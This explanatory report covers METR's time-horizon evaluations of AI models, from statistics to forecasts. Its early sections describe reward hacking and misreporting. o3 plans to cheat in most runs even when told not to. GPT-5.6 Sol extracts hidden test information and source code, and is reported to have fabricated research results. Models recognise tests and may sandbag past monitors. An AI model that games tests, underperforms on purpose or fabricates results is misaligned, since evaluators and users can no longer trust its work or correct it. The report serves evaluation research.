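METR looks for reward hacking in two ways. On tasks with open-ended scores, staff inspect runs that did implausibly well. This doesn't work for tasks that an agent can only pass or fail, so for those another language model reads each transcript and flags suspicious behaviour. Both methods raise many false alarms, and people make the final decision. When METR compared the methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, both caught two hacks, only the language model caught another two, and only the score check caught one more. Because each method missed at least one hack, METR thinks its counts may be significant underestimates.

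The language model that checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better. It flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of those. In a separate test, it caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models. That test could include only hacks that somebody had already noticed, so it is weak evidence of how many subtle ones the checker misses.

The reviewers also face borderline cases. In one task, o3 often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were available and wrote code to read them, although there were none to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit probably came from training, but conceded that it may not really be cheating.

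Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacks followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so it had not simply misunderstood what people wanted. METR knew of only one human baseliner who had cheated in a similar way, although baseliners earned more for better results.

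Developers could train a model against a monitor that penalises cheating, but METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat less visibly. METR would rather they use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, cheating had become so common that METR could not produce a usable figure for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with ReAct. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. On another, it recovered hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

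| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a 16-hour task. It passes once and fails once without cheating, and passes the other four times by cheating. Its success rate is 17% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if it drops them and 83% if it counts them as successes. When this happens on several of the longest tasks, the choice of rule changes the fitted curve substantially.

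None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have done the work without cheating, although it may never have tried. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Dropping them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed, dropping those runs also made it look more capable than it was. Both of the higher estimates are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with this suite unreliable.

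METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is consistent with that conclusion. It would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

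The lowest figure is a reasonable guide for a user who would reject any work done by cheating. It is less useful for ruling out dangerous abilities, because a model that habitually cheats may be able to do more than it does in runs where it doesn't cheat. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the test setup may cause some of the cheating. But the model also cheated outside METR's tests. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

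### Deliberate underperformance and test recognition

Reward hacking makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, does the opposite. A model might sandbag if it worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In one run, GPT-5 correctly named METR and the task, the RE-Bench problem about repairing a language model's embeddings, in its written reasoning. In other runs it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. OpenAI's system card reports that METR had a language model check 789 GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But people who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach depending on the kind of test it thought it was in.

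METR's check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was smaller, covering 81 transcripts. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, and all seven were false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it would probably have detected frequent and open sandbagging. It could easily have missed sandbagging that was rare or did not show in the reasoning, and METR doubted that it would find direct evidence if sandbagging were happening.

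A model that tries to game a test may also misjudge the test's purpose. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging. Forkast reports that Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples in which it tried to work out what the test was for. Its strategies were therefore ineffective, but a more capable model might guess correctly.

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if training hasn't taught the model to conceal it, and only the developer knows how it trained the model. For GPT-5, METR therefore sent OpenAI an assurance checklist, a set of questions about matters that METR could not test for itself. OpenAI's answers included these assurances:

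- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities that METR measured were consistent with what OpenAI expected from the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

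The last answer is also relevant to under-elicitation, since a developer may have spent months learning how to get the best performance from its model, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Both conditions made it less likely that the model could have tampered with the evidence.

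METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the checklist increased METR's confidence that the GPT-5 results were not misleading. But the checklist depends on trusting the answers, and METR assumed those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true without verifying them. Outsiders also cannot read the full checklist for GPT-5, because METR removed some of the details and wording from its public report. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that the removals did not affect the conclusions.

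OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR cautions against treating the Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

As models approach dangerous levels of ability, METR expects to need much more rigorous methods. For example, evaluators could train the model further for the test, which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

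### Signs that a run should not be trusted

A failed run is weak evidence of a model's inability if the model refused the task or its tools did not work. UK AISI found both problems when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests. Scoring errors can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. When METR compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by checking tasks on which one scaffold did far worse than another.

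A successful run needs checking if the score is implausibly high, if the program finishes in almost no time, or if the agent spent its effort on the scoring program instead of the task. The reviewer may need to know the subject well, because a clever optimisation and a hack can look alike in code.

If every model fails the same task, the task may be broken. To check how far above existing agents its 2025 suite could measure, METR estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best existing agent on each task. The estimate was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the tasks METR suspected were faulty. METR considers both figures too high because they combine each agent's luckiest results and may include reward hacks. The figures are still some evidence that the suite could measure an agent much more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

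An overall result is doubtful if it conflicts with other evidence or if, like Sol's, it depends heavily on how evaluators treat a few runs. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt two software projects that would each take a person more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, which was consistent with its modest gain in time horizon.

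METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

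## Calculating a time horizon from passes and failures

Once METR has scored a model's attempts, it has the model's success rate on each task and the time the task takes a human. It then fits a curve relating the two, which falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards near-certain failure on the longest.

### The formula

The curve has the equation

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

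Here *t* is the human time of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon in the same units. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The logarithms have base 2, so the difference between them is the number of doublings between *t* and *h*. For example, a task an eighth as long as the horizon is three doublings below it. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and σ(0) is one half.

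The remaining symbol, β, sets how steeply the curve falls. Each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original task suite, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by about 1.8. Some of METR's documents use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which makes β about 0.87 for the same curve.

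If β is close to zero, human time is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed, so the horizon is not very meaningful. For example, on a test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a β below 0.25.

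### A worked example

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes. With the average β of 0.6, its predicted chance of success on a 15-minute task is

log₂ 137 − log₂ 15 = 7.10 − 3.91 = 3.19

0.6 × 3.19 = 1.91

σ(1.91) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.91)) ≈ 87%.

For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes, the difference is negative:

log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 = 7.10 − 8.91 = −1.81

0.6 × (−1.81) = −1.09

σ(−1.09) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.09)) ≈ 25%.

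To find the 80% time horizon, work backwards. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

137 / 2^2.31 = 137 / 4.96 ≈ 28 minutes.

METR reported 25 minutes. The small gap arises because 0.6 is the average β over many models. A β just under 0.57 would give 25 minutes.

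### Fitting the curve

Two tasks are few enough to fit the curve by hand. Suppose a model passes five of six attempts at a 15-minute task and one of six at an eight-hour task. The odds of passing are 5 to 1 on the first and 1 to 5 on the second, so the 50% point lies midway between the two lengths on the doubling scale, at √(15 × 480) ≈ 85 minutes. The natural logarithm of the odds falls by 3.22 over the five doublings from 15 minutes to eight hours, so β is 3.22 / 5 ≈ 0.64.

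No curve of this kind can match the success rates on all 228 tasks in TH1.1. METR instead finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. It does this separately for each model by maximising

Σ *w* × (*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)),

where *S* is the model's success rate on a task, *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts, and *w* is the task's weight.

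A task from a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*. If there are 16 crossword tasks, each counts a quarter as much as a standalone task, and the whole family counts as much as four standalone tasks. This is a compromise between treating the tasks as 16 separate pieces of evidence and treating them as one. The choice of weights matters little, since METR found that removing them changed horizons by less than 10%.

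Converting every score to a pass or a fail has a larger effect. It discards partial progress, such as a machine learning result that is good but below the human standard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of METR's original paper, also reports a curve fitted to the unconverted scores, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. Kwa, West and colleagues thought the fit to unconverted scores overstated what recent models could do, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to reach the human standard half the time.

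### The regularisation error

Until March 2026, METR's calculation made every curve slightly too flat because it included regularisation, a penalty that statisticians often add so that a fit doesn't follow the noise in a small data set. METR's code maximised ten times the sum above minus β², which pulled the slope β towards zero. METR later acknowledged that there was no good justification for this.

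A flatter curve has its 50% point further from most of the data. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a β of 0.6 puts its 50% point at about 5 hours, while a β of 0.5, which gives a flatter curve, puts it at about 6.8 hours. A weak model fails most of the suite, so the same flattening moves its 50% point towards shorter tasks.

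METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The penalty had lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models. METR's code still contains the penalty, but the fit now has a weight of 100,000 instead of ten, so the penalty has no practical effect.

### The confidence interval

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a bootstrap, which means recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the data. It first draws task families at random, with replacement, so some families appear twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each chosen family and draws attempts at each chosen task. After recalculating the weights, it fits a new curve and records the horizon. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

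The bootstrap draws whole task families first because drawing tasks one by one would treat passes on similar tasks as independent, which would make the interval too narrow.

For GPT-5, the 95% interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide partly because the model was near the limit of the task suite. According to METR's January 2026 note on limitations, the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. When few tasks are close to the horizon in length, one or two extra passes can move it noticeably.

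Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks and a resample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Even so, according to the January note, there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from random variation between attempts. It doesn't account for uncertainty in the human times or for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape.

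### Horizons at 80% and 99%

The curve has only two parameters, *h* and β, so METR calculates the 80% horizon from them instead of measuring it separately. Results on very long tasks therefore affect the 80% horizon as much as they affect the rest of the curve.

This can produce odd results. Take the GPT-5 example again, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 28. Suppose a new version does better only on very long tasks, and the best fit is now an *h* of 200 minutes and a β of 0.45. The 80% horizon falls to

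200 / 2^(1.386 / 0.45) ≈ 24 minutes,

although the new version is no worse at anything. A more flexible curve could avoid this. METR's note gives several reasons for not using one: the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought, METR wanted a method that people could easily understand, the suite had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and reproducing the analysis already took about 300,000 fits.

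The formula also gives a 99% horizon. Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.60, which puts GPT-5's 99% horizon 7.66 doublings below 137 minutes, at about 41 seconds. But that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human times, more than the whole suite contains.

A model that succeeds at 95% of 41-second tasks has a 36% chance of passing 20 of them in a row, so a perfect score on 20 tasks would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. A perfect score on 300 independent tasks would be stronger evidence, because a model with a 99% success rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. The tasks must also be varied, or they may not include the kind that the model would fail in practice.

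The tasks would need to be nearly free of faults as well. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score more than 98% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR's suites have not met this standard. METR found seven faulty tasks while testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which would make up about 4% of a 170-task suite.

### Other curves

In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR tested how much its results depend on the logistic curve. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the lower end of this model's curve.

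In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than its real performance. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The cause is that maximum likelihood penalizes a failure more heavily when the curve gave success a higher probability. A failure on an easy task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts about ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A few such failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, so this affects the published figures.

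METR tried several ways to avoid the problem. A reliability ceiling caps predicted success at 99.5%, so a rare failure on an easy task is less surprising. A fixed slope gives every model the same β. A Weibull curve, from survival analysis, treats a task's length like a patient's age and failure like death. METR also corrected these fits for noise in the human times.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50% horizon after noise correction | 80% horizon after noise correction |
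|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Fixed slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

The approximate figures follow from the percentage changes that METR gives for the noise correction.

Other versions kept the reliability ceiling but allowed for similar results across repeated attempts at a task, or used a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Some minimised squared errors, which reduces the influence of surprising failures. The simplest approaches assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. One averaged the success rate over tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

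Across all the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Across recent models, the alternative methods mostly lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and often raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Estimates usually changed less for models further from the suite's limit.

METR then tested each curve by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the omitted results. The fixed slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. The fixed slope puts Opus 4.6's horizon at little more than eight hours, which is a good reason to think that 12 hours was too high.

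The noise correction is less certain. The longest listed task times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. But when it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts works in the opposite direction from the noise correction, so applying either alone could be misleading.

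METR also repeated the calculation without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. On one, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. On three others, success rates had risen from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the results looked legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation problems.

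Most of the alternatives stayed within the published confidence intervals, though these are very wide. METR concluded that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

All of METR's logistic curves assume that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026. They started from METR's fixed-slope version, because it predicted better than the original, and rewrote it as

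ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α is the AI system's ability. They then replaced log₂ *t* with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. Their spline can bend, but it can never slope downwards, so a longer task can't have a lower predicted difficulty. METR had tried splines too, without beating the fixed slope, but had fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 AI systems, which gave them much more data with which to find its shape.

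Their second approach used item-response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams. It lets an examiner estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR's method comes from this theory but takes each task's difficulty from its human time. Kwa and colleagues point out that this gives each model's ability in hours and minutes, and that one model's horizon does not depend on how the others performed. The disadvantage is that the method treats two tasks with the same human time as equally difficult.

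Nguyen and Fithian let tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty. They model a task's difficulty as the value of the spline at its human time, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. To calculate a horizon, they average over the range of difficulties they expect among new tasks of a given length.

They also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts by one AI system at the same task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, as the simpler model assumes, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Eight attempts at a task therefore provide much less than eight times as much information as one.

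The spline was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it was nearly flat. In that range, a small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 4 minutes to 15.

To check that their curves were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both of their versions had lower average errors than the fixed-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. But for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves nearly coincide. The new curves therefore change the estimates for 2023 and 2024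 more than those for recent models.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of ability, α, after rescaling. The two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's method may in effect measure general ability on the suite and express it in hours. If so, the figures would still rank models well, even where they are wrong about the length of task a model completes half the time.

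The two statisticians recommend continuing to publish time horizons, but with two extra charts. The first plots the estimated difficulty of every task against its human time. A steep slope means that human time predicts difficulty well. If the slope changes, equal multiples of human time aren't comparable across different parts of the scale. The second chart plots each system's predicted success against its release date, with a separate line for each of several task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the lines for two lengths run close together, as those for 4 and 15 minutes do, a longer horizon in that range is weak evidence of greater ability.

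When the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty poorly, evaluators could plot α itself. But α has no natural unit, and few people outside the field would know how to interpret a rise from 1.2 to 1.9.

The charts will matter more as evaluators add longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours of human time. If it flattens again, a small improvement could look like a jump in time horizon from a week to a month, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks based on a straight line would not reveal the flat stretch.

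## Reading the trend and forecasting from it

METR plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date to see how fast models are improving. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals. An asterisk in the table marks a suite that METR has since replaced.

| Model | Date | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
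|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | TH1* | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1* | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | TH1.1* | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1* | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1* | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1* | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1* | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
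| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1* | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | TH1.1* | 11.3 h (not robust) | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | TH2 | about a working week | – |

METR published the figures for GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 in January 2026, before the March correction, so those for recent models are somewhat too high. METR did not rerun GPT-2 on TH1.1 because its scaffold would have needed major changes, so the GPT-2 figure is the older one from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and the one for GPT-6 Astra from Faisal.

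The series has gaps because METR does not test every model. In 2026 its measurements page listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR (2026) summarized its early testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 in words, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this assessment mainly on one machine learning task and on information from Anthropic.

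### Fitting a doubling time

METR fits the trend only to models that had the longest horizon when they came out. There were 17 of these in TH1 and 11 in TH1.1. The line has the equation

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time is 1/*b*.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months. That is log₂(320/60) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. A line fitted to all the record-setting models is less affected by an error in any one measurement.

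A doubling time of *d* months means that horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year:

7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times a year.

METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR compared its two suites over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth at the TH1.1 rate |
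|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The TH1.1 figure for the whole period uses TH1 results for models from before 2023. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

Much of the variation in doubling-time estimates comes from the starting date of the fit. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is half a doubling in 14 months. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 it rose 64-fold, or six doublings in about 18 months. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of the slow period, which may describe the current pace better but leaves fewer models to fit.

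The choice of task suite also affects the estimated doubling time. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by about 20%, because the measured horizons of older models fell and those of recent models rose. The new estimate lies within TH1's confidence interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval reflects how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

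METR also changed its testing software between the two versions, which seems to have mattered much less. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. Switching to the new software changed GPT-4o's horizon from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119.

In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), citing The Information. This is longer than January's 89 days, but METR had changed the suite and tested new models in the meantime, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, which would hide the change of pace since then.

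### Why the pace increased

The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated both steps.

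On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

It also could not show which feature of these models was responsible, because within a few months developers had expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computation per answer, and trained them to reason in writing.

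Reinforcement learning fits the pattern well. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace.

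Some of the growth in time horizons comes from using more computation per task. This probably explains more of the growth in UK AISI's cyber tests than in METR's results, since larger token budgets did little to improve the performance of the 2025 models METR tested. It matters for forecasts because a developer that lengthens horizons by spending more on each task will eventually reach the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

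Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the flat stretch of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading models crossed it between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so modest gains in ability could have produced large gains in horizon. The flat stretch can't explain the later growth from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, which took just under a year, a doubling roughly every three months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only eight hours, as METR's fixed-slope curve implies, the doubling time was still less than four months.

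The tasks in the suite can also make progress look faster or slower. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all the tasks between two and four hours long, of which there were only six, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Its author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about teaching the model such skills. If so, a later model trained with less caution would appear to jump in general ability, partly because of the change in policy.

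AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. But the trend in time horizons had already steepened in 2024, so something else must have started the acceleration. The best candidates are reinforcement learning and heavier use of computation.

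Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. This is a more basic objection to any claim of acceleration. The horizon in hours curves upwards, while its logarithm was nearly straight until 2024, and neither is the correct measure of ability. The faster doubling describes the length of tasks that models can complete. Showing that their underlying ability is also growing faster would take a further argument.

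### Slowdown, steady growth or speed-up

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computation that developers paid for, so they could increase it much faster than their total spending, but they can't do so once it takes up a large share. The post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Growth in total computation is also limited, since sustaining it after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

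Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives almost seven doublings, while one of seven months gives about three and a half. Horizons would end up roughly ten times as long as on the old trend, and models would keep that lead after growth slowed. The post also notes that computation and time horizons had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If horizons can grow tenfold a year without faster growth in computation, progress depends less on computation than it seemed to, which somewhat weakens the case for expecting a slowdown.

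Readers of the post saw signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizons. One thought these horizons had risen quickly while developers expanded reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another pointed out that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had drawn much attention, lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the regularisation error and a few failures on easy tasks could both have lowered the 80% figures. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

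By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would reach 40 hours, or one work week, in August 2026. If they doubled every seven months, they would reach it in February 2027. In November, METR reported horizons of about a week. That clearly fits the faster rate better, though the comparison spans two task suites and the starting point is uncertain.

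METR uses an exponential curve, which assumes a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped curve that many technologies follow, because the data don't show growth levelling off. Until they do, small changes in the results would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

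Epoch AI's analysis is evidence against a single exponential trend over the whole period since 2023. It is consistent with a steady exponential since reasoning models arrived, which its best-performing fit assumes. A hyperbola and an exponential can also look alike over two years and then give very different forecasts for the third.

One argument for a further speed-up is that AI will help build better AI. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that companies could do research about twice as fast once horizons reach around six months, which would happen in early 2028 at the recent pace. But in November 2026, when horizons were closer to a week, METR estimated that Anthropic's research speed-up was already close to a factor of two, so this feedback may have started earlier than the post expected.

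Cotra, who works at METR, gives a different reason, based on how easily tasks can be divided. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that takes years of work should nearly always be divided. Most very long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

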